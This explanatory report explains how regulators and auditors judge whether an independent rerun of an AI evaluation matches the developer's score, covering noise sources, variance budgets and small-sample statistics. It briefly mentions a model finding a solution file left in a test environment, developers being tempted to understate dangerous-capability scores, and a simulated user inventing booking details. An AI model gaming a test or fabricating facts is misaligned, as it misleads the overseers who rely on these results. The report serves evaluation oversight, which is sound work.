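# Deciding when an outside rerun of an AI evaluation counts as matching the original

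## What an outside rerun is and what it can match

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives a model, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, both to show customers how capable it is and to check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The second kind are called dangerous-capability evaluations. An outside rerun is a repeat of a developer's evaluation by someone independent of the developer, such as a regulator, auditor, government institute or university group. The two scores will usually differ a little, so someone has to decide whether the results match, whether there is a real discrepancy, or whether there is too little data to tell, in which case the rerun is inconclusive. That decision depends on how much of the original test the outsider repeated and which feature of the result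 should agree.

### From task to score

Capture-the-flag contests are a standard computer security exercise in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions into a public test for AI models.

Each task, or item, comes with a description of the goal, some starter files, and a grader that holds the correct flag. In the item MOTP, for instance, the model faces a login page that requires a one-time password. The starter files leak the username and password, and a type-checking bug lets an attacker skip the one-time password.

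A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to attack anything. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the main scaffold that Zhang and colleagues built, the model reads its instructions and its last three exchanges, then writes a response containing one command. The software runs that command in a Linux container and adds the output to the model's memory. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit of 15 rounds. Each full attempt at an item is a trial. The grader gives a trial 1 if the flag is right and 0 if not, and the score is the average over the 40 items, so each item is worth 2.5 percentage points.

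With one trial per item, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 40 items, or 12.5%. With three trials per item and credit for the best of them, the same model in the same scaffold solved 7, or 17.5%. The first figure estimates pass@1 and the second estimates pass@3, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, averaged over items. These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 17.5% in the same paper, on single trials, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 17.5% on the same test in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), at pass@10. The three models' scores are equal but measure different things, because each allowed a different number of trials per item.

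Two runs of the same test can even use different items. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench came from 37 tasks, because infrastructure problems kept the developer from running the rest. The paper counts 42 tasks in the full list. The model solved about 20 tasks, which would be 50% of a 40-task list or 48% of the 42-task list if the untested tasks counted as failures.

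### Rescoring, re-executing, rebuilding

The least an outsider can do is rescore. The developer hands over its saved transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and every output it received, and the outsider applies the scoring rule again. No new trials take place, so chance has no way in. With a grader that merely compares strings, the two results should agree on every item, and any difference points to the grading: a bug, another rule for what counts as solved, a dropped item, a slip in the averaging. (Where a second language model does the grading, its judgements can vary too.)

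Rescoring doesn't establish where the transcripts came from. If a developer ran the test five times and kept only the best run, rescoring will confirm that run's score without revealing the other four. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists protection against this kind of cherry-picking as a benefit of outside access, but an outsider who only rescores doesn't provide it. Unlike scores alone, transcripts do let a reader see whether the model solved the task or found a solution file left in the test environment.

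A regulator may not have enough transcripts to rescore an evaluation. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits developers who sign it to send the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five transcripts out of 40 are enough to see how the grader behaves, but far too few to recompute the score.

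Re-execution goes further, because the outsider runs the developer's own pipeline again, with the same items, prompts, scaffold, limits and grader, and collects fresh trials. A model may solve an item on one trial and fail it on the next, so results differ by chance. This spread is called run-to-run variance. Setting the temperature (the control on randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero does not remove it. Outputs still vary with such things as how the provider's servers batch requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. The model may also have changed between the two runs. It may be a newer version, run at a lower numerical precision to save computation, or have safeguards switched on that were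 off before. For this reason, the Network advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and every setting.

A re-execution keeps the rest of the pipeline fixed, including its mistakes, so a grader that accepts a wrong flag will accept it both times. Agreement between the two runs is good evidence that the result is repeatable but weak evidence that it is right.

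In a rebuild, the outsider writes a new pipeline from the developer's documentation. Chance and changes in the model can make the results differ, and so can every choice the documentation leaves vague. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows how many choices a pipeline can involve. Its version of Cybench has 39 challenges. The model gets a bash tool and a Python tool and may submit up to three flags per challenge. The grader looks for the flag anywhere in the submission and ignores capitalization. The final score averages three independent runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues took the best of three in their scaffold comparison. These choices are legitimate, but they make the score a different quantity from theirs.

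An outsider also can't correct for such differences with a fixed adjustment. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the scaffold, letting the model type into a simulated terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20% and GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. These shifts amount to one and three items, so they may be partly luck, but they go in opposite directions. After taking part in a joint exercise on AI agents, the European Commission's own testers similarly concluded that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly affect its results (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

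A rebuild uses independently written code, which is unlikely to repeat the developer's bugs, so agreement between the two pipelines is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the pipelines differ in so many ways. The International Network advises that graders and scoring criteria should always be comparable, while prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do. An outsider who reuses the developer's items and grader, and rebuilds only the scaffold and prompts, has fewer possible explanations to consider if the results differ.

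Where time allows, doing all three, starting with the one that takes the least effort, helps to find the source of a gap. If the developer reports 50%, rescoring gives 50%, re-execution gives 48% and a rebuild gives 30%, the rebuilt pipeline is the first place to look.

### Score, pattern and conclusion

People who say that a rerun "matched" may mean that the overall score agreed, that the model solved the same items, or that both results fell on the same side of a risk threshold. Even on a small test, a rerun can match in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a test has ten items with one trial each, and the developer has declared in advance that a model solving half or more of them is over the threshold.

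| Run | Items solved | Score | Items with the same outcome as the original | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | – | No |
| Rerun A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40% | 2 of 10 | No |
| Rerun B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Rerun C | 1 | 10% | 7 of 10 | No |

Rerun A has exactly the same score as the original and leads to the same decision, but the two runs have no solved items in common. If items 1 to 4 test web security and items 5 to 8 test cryptography, the runs show different skills, and somebody should check whether a tool was broken and whether both runs used the same model. Rerun B matches the original on nearly every item but leads to the opposite decision. Rerun C's score differs from the original by 30 points, but the decision is the same.

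The pattern of results across items matters because an average can hide what a model is good at. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low result in one area is weak evidence about the danger in another. Comparing patterns requires the result for each item, not just the overall percentage. A single trial per item gives a noisy pattern, so it is better to compare each item's success rate over several trials.

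A regulator mostly acts on the conclusion. Developers who sign the EU code define measurable tiers of risk, largely in terms of what a model can do, and apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute likewise wants to decide beforehand which results count as above a threshold. Two runs are more likely to reach the same conclusion when their scores are far from the threshold. On a 40-item test with a threshold of 20, scores of 0 and 4 lead to the same conclusion, while scores of 19 and 20 lead to different ones even though they differ by only one item. A report of a match therefore needs to specify what matched.

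### Who may rerun a test, and to what tolerance

Anyone with the money can rerun a public test on a public model, and Zhang and colleagues released their code and data partly to allow this. But not just anyone can rerun tests on unreleased models or versions with the safeguards removed.

In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, roughly one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do this to check a provider's compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and may request access through an interface or by other means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI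 Office may open a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal testing, which is the obvious time to ask for the pipeline. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the machines that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also specify minimum speeds and have the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluation. In principle, then, it could carry out any of the reruns described above.

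Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives a rule for comparing the Commission's score with the developer's. Neither sets a tolerance, which is a limit, fixed in advance, on how far two results can differ and still count as a match.

The code of practice comes closer to defining a match but sets no numerical tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the code or show compliance in some other way. Signatories commit to reproducible evaluations, and the glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent" results with the same data, code and conditions, which describes a re-execution. An appendix uses the phrase "negligible margin of error", but only for judging whether a new model scores no higher than an older one already accepted as safe. Under the International Network's guidance,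 which is just as loose, evaluators should check that early results are "broadly consistent" with the developer's scores and look into "substantial discrepancies". An outsider who wants a numerical tolerance will have to choose and defend one.

The American arrangement is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Stan's list of commitments does not mention repeating a developer's tests.

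Permission to rerun an evaluation is also of little use without enough time. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the computing budget should cover reruns. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What a developer gains from a score

Customers compare models by their scores on commercial benchmarks, such as coding or mathematics tests, so a developer gains from a high score and is tempted to report its best run or the most flattering settings.

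On a dangerous-capability test, by contrast, a developer gains from a low score. Signatories of the EU code may not release a model whose risks they find unacceptable, so a high score can mean delay and expensive safeguards. If a model scores no higher than a safe reference model on suitable benchmarks, and meets some further conditions, the code also exempts its developer from bringing in independent evaluators for that risk (Samwald and colleagues). This is awkward, because a test that understated the danger could help to remove the outside check that might have exposed the error. To guard against this, the code requires a wide safety margin in the comparison and strong elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, compute and tuning used to draw out what a model can do.

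So the direction of a discrepancy matters. A lower score when a coding benchmark is rerun fits the suspicion that the developer inflated the original result. If the rerun scores lower on a hacking test, the developer reported more danger than the outsider could find. A developer has little reason to fake that, so the outsider may have drawn out less of the model's ability. This is only a starting presumption, and it is weaker for cybersecurity than for biology, because a company that sells security tools has reason to advertise a model that hacks well.

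Outsiders have interests too. Before the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Under the American pledges, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to find a match.

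## How far scores move between honest reruns

Two runs of the same test can give different scores even when neither tester has made a mistake or hidden anything. The model may word its answers differently, a machine may run out of memory, or a second model that grades the answers may grade the same answer differently. Some of this variation is random and shrinks when a tester averages several runs. The rest comes from differences in set-up that shift the score in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't remove it.

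### The model's choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. In an agentic test, where the model takes many steps with tools, a different word early on can lead to a different command, then different output for the model to read, and finally a different result.

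Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between reruns of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model tries to fix 500 real issues from software projects and automated tests check each fix. They ran the whole test ten times in each of 12 configurations (three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds and two temperatures), for 60,000 trials in all. Although nothing changed between the ten runs of a configuration, the best and worst single-run pass@1 scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation of a run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

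A comparison involves two such scores. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. On a 500-item test, about one in 20 pairs of honest single runs will therefore differ by more than 4 points, and the differences tend to be larger on shorter tests.

One of the 500 items shows how reruns can end with different results. The task was to add a method to a component of Django, a web framework. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

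Averaging over hundreds of items hides how much the score on a single item can change between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model's scores on a long task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though every run started from the same state.

When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the spread did not fall for any of their six pairs of model and scaffold, and it grew for some. Changing the temperature can also change the average score. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for coding, solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point at both settings. An outsider who lowered the temperature to reduce noise would have introduced an 11-point discrepancy.

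### Rounding errors in the servers

The variation that remains at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, comes largely from rounding. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on how many requests they handle at once. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can reverse their ranking, and the answers from the two runs diverge from there.

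In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation dropped to 0 on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

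The 9-point figure corresponds to fewer than three problems, and much of it is due to the small size of the test. An outsider who has the model's weights can switch to 32-bit arithmetic, which takes some extra computing time. An outsider who uses the model through the developer's interface usually can't choose the arithmetic and has to average several runs instead.

### Machines, time limits and lost connections

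An agent that writes and runs programs also needs a computer to run them on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) began with a mismatch between the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and those on the official leaderboard. An outside tester might find the same kind of discrepancy.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced the recommendation as a hard limit and killed any task that exceeded it even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes. Anthropic ran the test at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The unlimited set-up scored 6 points higher than the strict one.

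As resources rose from the strict limit to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the change in score was within noise because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources had made the test easier by letting the model succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic found a smaller effect on 227 SWE-bench problems, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

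Repeating the test won't remove a gap of this sort. If the developer uses large machines and the regulator rents small ones, the regulator will keep getting lower scores. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they didn't measure this. Most outsiders can't reserve machines for their evaluations as a developer can, but they can spread the runs over several days.

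Anthropic's remedy is to find the range of resources over which the score stays flat, then guarantee each task the lower end of that range and cut it off only at the upper end. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used this method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Outside testers can also see from the version number whether old scores still count. A change to the tasks, prompts or resources raises the first number, and everyone must run the test again. A change to the grader raises the second, and saved results only need regrading. Changes to documentation and the like raise the third, and old scores remain valid.

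Connections to the model can fail too, and two testers who treat failed requests differently can get different scores from identical answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, sent the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond to several open models through different hosting companies, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits or cut answers short, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if the request still failed. This is a sensible way to compare hosts but would be a bad way to measure a model, and Epoch AI doesn't normally do it.

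### Simulated users

In some tests, the agent talks to a customer or colleague, usually played by a second language model. In τ-bench, a family of customer-service tests, the agent must get information from this simulated user, follow company policy and make the right changes in a database.

Which model simulates the customer affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 3.5 points respectively.

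*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) did the same with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, and seven simulators on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. About half of that spread comes from one simulator, GPT-5.4-mini; without it, the lowest score is 72.0%. Some of the remaining spread may be chance, since there was only one trial per task.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulators followed their instructions. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent needed about one fewer tool call. Two runs can therefore produce matching scores even though the agent had an easier job in one of them. An outsider should use the same version of the developer's simulator, with the same instructions, and read some of the conversations.

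### Graders

A language model that grades essays, plans or long transcripts can give different verdicts on the same text. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of the models tested on open-ended chat questions, yet when it judged the same answers three times, it gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Average scores vary less than individual scores because errors in opposite directions cancel. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

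Grading errors cancel out less when a test is all-or-nothing. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write follow-up papers to published research, and counted a paper as valid only if it met every condition on a list. One wrong verdict can then make a valid paper count as invalid. Lee and colleagues averaged four gradings by GPT-6-Astra for each condition, which makes such errors less likely. An outsider can cheaply measure the grader's share of the noise by having it grade the same saved transcripts several times.

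### Changing one setting at a time

In the International Network's third joint exercise, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench and the 79 mostly easier ones in Intercode (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The starting set-up allowed ten trials per task at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 2.5 million tokens per trial and tools for running shell commands and Python. Each participant then changed different settings, one at a time. The exercise therefore measured how sensitive the scores were to the settings, not whether three institutes would get the same score from the same set-up.

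The participants analysed the results with HiBayES, a statistical framework developed by the UK institute. It estimates the effects of all the settings at once, while accounting for differences in task difficulty and similarities between tasks from the same benchmark. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect.

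This is more reassuring than the European Commission's summary of the exercise, which stressed that small design changes can matter. But "no significant effect" means only that the effect could not be distinguished from chance. Some of the drops would still be enough to start a dispute between a developer and a regulator. On Intercode, Model E's average fell from 67.5% to 62.0% under a prompt that asked for more explicit reasoning, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% under a prompt with a worked example.

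Some changes affected scores less than one might expect. Doubling the token limit hardly raised Model E's score on Cybench, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed trials. Without the Python tool, both models ran Python from the command line. Their success rates fell only slightly, but their token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Both models were weak by current standards, solving roughly a tenth of Cybench, and a stronger model might benefit more from a higher token limit.

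The test environment also caused trouble. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. An outsider whose machines have internet access might in effect be running an easier test.

Over ten trials, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks (57%) on some trials but not others, and Model E did so on 39 (49%). All run-to-run variance comes from tasks that a model solves only some of the time, so counting these tasks in a small pilot is a quick way to gauge how noisy a planned rerun will be. In the exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five trials and then levelled off.

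### Two institutes, two pipelines

When an outsider rebuilds the whole pipeline, many of these differences arise at once. They may matter little for simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond matched those of independent testers, even though everyone words the prompt differently. The effect can be larger on agentic tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where switching only the scaffold changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

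In June 2026 the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes published a direct comparison of two pipelines. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) tests whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work. Each institute designed six scenarios. In one of Singapore's, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and circulate a summary of the previous one. The notes mention that the agent's employer may sue that company, so the agent must remind its own colleagues of this without telling the outsiders.

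Every scenario has yes-or-no criteria for correctness (whether the agent did the job) and safety (whether it handled the data properly). The meeting scenario has four correctness criteria and three safety criteria. A run counts as fully correct and fully safe only if it meets all the criteria that apply.

Both institutes tested models A, B and C, running each model ten times on each of the 12 scenarios. They also shared the criteria and a fourth model, D, which played the user and graded the runs. They built the rest separately. Singapore wrote its own software, while Korea built on Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK institute. Singapore's tools were imitations or local copies, whereas Korea connected some to live services. Singapore's software alternated between agent and user, but Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps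 and Korea after 150 messages, and one step can produce several messages.

The table gives the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe. A positive gap means that Singapore's figure was higher.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline | Gap in points | Gap if excluded runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 10/60 (16.7%) | 9/60 (15.0%) | +1.7 | +1.7 |
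| Singapore's six | B | 35/60 (58.3%) | 21/60 (35.0%) | +23.3 | +23.3 |
| Singapore's six | C | 14/60 (23.3%) | 16/60 (26.7%) | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Korea's six | A | 12/56 (21.4%) | 12/60 (20.0%) | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Korea's six | B | 20/55 (36.4%) | 19/60 (31.7%) | +4.7 | +1.7 |
| Korea's six | C | 10/52 (19.2%) | 11/60 (18.3%) | +0.9 | −1.7 |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within 5 points of each other, which is closer than one might expect given the differences between the pipelines. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, which had 35 successes in one pipeline and 21 in the other. Whether that gap counts as a discrepancy depends on the tolerance, but the published figures help locate it.

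The gap comes from correctness, not safety. Model B met every applicable safety criterion in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore's pipeline and 59 of 60 in Korea's. In both pipelines, it succeeded in every run of one of the six scenarios, an onboarding task. The whole difference arose in the other five, where it succeeded in 25 of 50 runs in Singapore's pipeline and 11 of 50 in Korea's. In Korea's pipeline, 16 of 290 safety criteria didn't apply because Model B didn't reach the point where it could have leaked anything, compared with none in Singapore's.

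Korea's way of handling the user is a plausible cause, since an agent that never calls the tool never gets the missing details. The study can't confirm this because the two pipelines differed in so many ways. Grading may also have contributed. People checked a tenth of the runs, and on these scenarios they disagreed with Model D's grading of Model B on 2 of 61 criteria in Korea's pipeline and on none in Singapore's.

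The all-or-nothing score also makes the gap look larger. Model B met 91.3% of the individual correctness criteria in one pipeline and 85.6% in the other, a difference of under 6 points. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies grading errors too. Across Singapore's checked runs, people and Model D agreed on 99.3% of the criteria but on only 91.7% of whole runs.

The denominators in the table differ because 17 runs on Korea's scenarios hit the step limit in Singapore's pipeline, and Singapore left them out of its percentages. Korea had no such runs. Counting them as failures, as in the last column, narrows the gap for Models A and B and reverses it for Model C. Model C's rate would be 16.7% if all eight of its excluded runs had failed and 30.0% (18 out of 60) if all had succeeded. The published 19.2% is near the bottom of that range. A step limit is part of the test, so there is a good case for counting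 these runs as failures, but both testers need to agree on this before they see the results.

The simulated user also caused some odd results. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, it began to act like an assistant and offered to do the agent's work. Those conversations generally recovered, but in a flight-booking run it invented a confirmation number and flight times for a booking the agent had been unable to verify, and the agent carried on as if they were real.

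### Drawing up a variance budget

Before a rerun, the outsider can write a variance budget, which lists everything that might make the two scores differ and estimates how many points each item could account for. Writing it in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away a gap afterwards.

The easiest step is to copy as much of the original setup as possible. The outsider asks the developer for the temperature and other sampling settings, the scaffold, the resource and time limits, the grader, any simulated user, and the rule for handling errors and unfinished runs. If a part of the setup is the same on both sides, the comparison doesn't need to allow for score differences caused by changing it.

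The outsider can estimate run-to-run noise by running the planned set-up several times. The spread of those scores already includes the effects of sampling and rounding, and also the grader's inconsistency if it grades each run afresh, so adding these separately would count them twice. If a single run has standard deviation *s*, and the developer averages *n* runs while the outsider averages *m*, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*). In honest reruns, about 95% of differences will fall within 1.96 times that figure.

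Suppose a test has 500 items and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. If the developer ran the test once and the outsider runs it five times, the margin is 3.2 points either way. Even unlimited runs by the outsider would only reduce the margin to 2.9 points, because the noise in the developer's single run remains. Five runs on each side would reduce it to 1.9. Each side needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, according to Bjarnason and colleagues, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point.

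What remains are differences in set-up that the outsider can't match. For these it helps to run part of the test at both ends of the plausible range, for instance with the least and the most memory that the developer might have used, and see how far the score moves. In this invented example, the developer used its own machines and didn't record their memory limits, and five items no longer work:

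| Source of difference | What the outsider does | Allowance in points |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | Averages five runs; the developer has one | 3.2 |
| Memory limits | Runs part of the test at both ends of the likely range | 2.0 |
| Five broken items out of 500 | Counts them first as all solved, then as all failed | 1.0 |
| Scaffold, prompts and grader | Uses the developer's own | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6.2** |

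Adding the allowances is cautious because it assumes that every difference shifts the score in the same direction. The 2 points for memory are in line with what Anthropic saw across moderate resource settings; with extreme settings, the allowance would have been 6. If 6.2 points is too much for the decision, finding out the developer's memory limits would remove 2 points, and four more runs by the developer would remove 1.3.

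## What small item counts do to the comparison

The margins in the variance budget above are for a test with 500 items. Specialised tests are usually much shorter, because experts have to write and check every item. Cybench, for example, has 40. Even a long test becomes a set of short ones when the tester reports each subject separately. FrontierMath spreads about 300 mathematics problems over 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three. On a 20-item test, each item is worth 5 percentage points, the standard formula for error bars stops working, and the noise depends heavily on how many items the model solves only some of the time.

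### The usual error bar

Most published error bars rest on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If a model solves a share *s* of *n* items, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, 95% of their 95% confidence intervals should contain the true success rate. The share that actually does is called the interval's coverage.

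Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations with known true success rates to test how often confidence intervals computed by several methods contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), making 80,000 simulated tests in all. At 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. They missed it more often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

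The formula fails near 0% and 100%. A model that fails every item gets an interval of zero width, as if the tester were certain that it could never succeed. If it solves one, two or three items out of 20, the interval extends below zero. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test in which agents spell out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter.

If a score of 0 out of 20 has a zero-width error bar, a rerun in which the model solves one item would seem to contradict the original result. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because zero is the score a developer would most like to report.

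Two other intervals held up well in the simulations. The Wilson interval contains every true rate under which the observed score would be unsurprising, and it uses the spread that each candidate rate implies instead of the spread at the observed score. For *S* items solved out of *n*, the 95% version is

centre = (*S* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(*S*(*n* − *S*)/*n* + 0.96)/(*n* + 3.84)

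The Beta interval is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After *S* successes in *n* items, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Standard statistical software computes both. For a 20-item test they give:

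| Items solved | Usual formula | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 12 | 38.5% to 81.5% | 38.7% to 78.1% | 38.4% to 78.2% |

A score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%, using the Wilson interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval goes up to 16.8%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is generally wider than it needs to be. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items and recommends Wilson for a single pass-or-fail score.

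### How low a rerun has to fall

Suppose the developer reports 12 out of 20 and the outsider gets 8 out of 20. Fisher's exact test is the standard way to compare two such counts. It pools the 40 trials, holds the total number of successes fixed at 20, and calculates how often a random split between the two runs would be at least this uneven. That probability, the p-value, is about 0.34, so a 20-point gap between runs this small is unremarkable.

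If the outsider gets 5 out of 20, the p-value is about 0.054, still above the conventional limit of 0.05. At 4 out of 20, it falls to about 0.02. By this test, the score has to drop from 60% to 20% before the outsider can report a discrepancy.

Fisher's test is overcautious on small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison, which takes the Beta distribution for each run and computes the distribution of the difference. For 12 and 5 out of 20, it gives a 98.6% probability that the original's success rate is higher, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. For 12 and 6, the interval includes zero. The two methods disagree about a rerun of exactly 5, which is a good reason to name the method before anyone sees the scores. Checking whether two error bars overlap is worse than either method. The Wilson intervals for 12 and 5 out of 20 run from 39% to 78% and from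 11% to 47%, so they overlap even though the Bayesian comparison finds a difference.

A p-value of 0.34 doesn't establish a match either. The Beta method gives an interval of roughly −10 to +45 points for the difference between 12 and 8 out of 20, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept a 45-point gap as a match. To declare a match, an equivalence test has to rule out differences larger than the tolerance.

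### The same items or other items

The calculations so far treat the items as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, so the error bars describe how the model would do on other items from that pool. A rerun tests only how the model would do if it tried the same items again.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), gives the two quantities separate names. Generalized accuracy is performance across all the questions that might have been in the benchmark, and benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions that are in it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a matching distinction between data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question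 differently.

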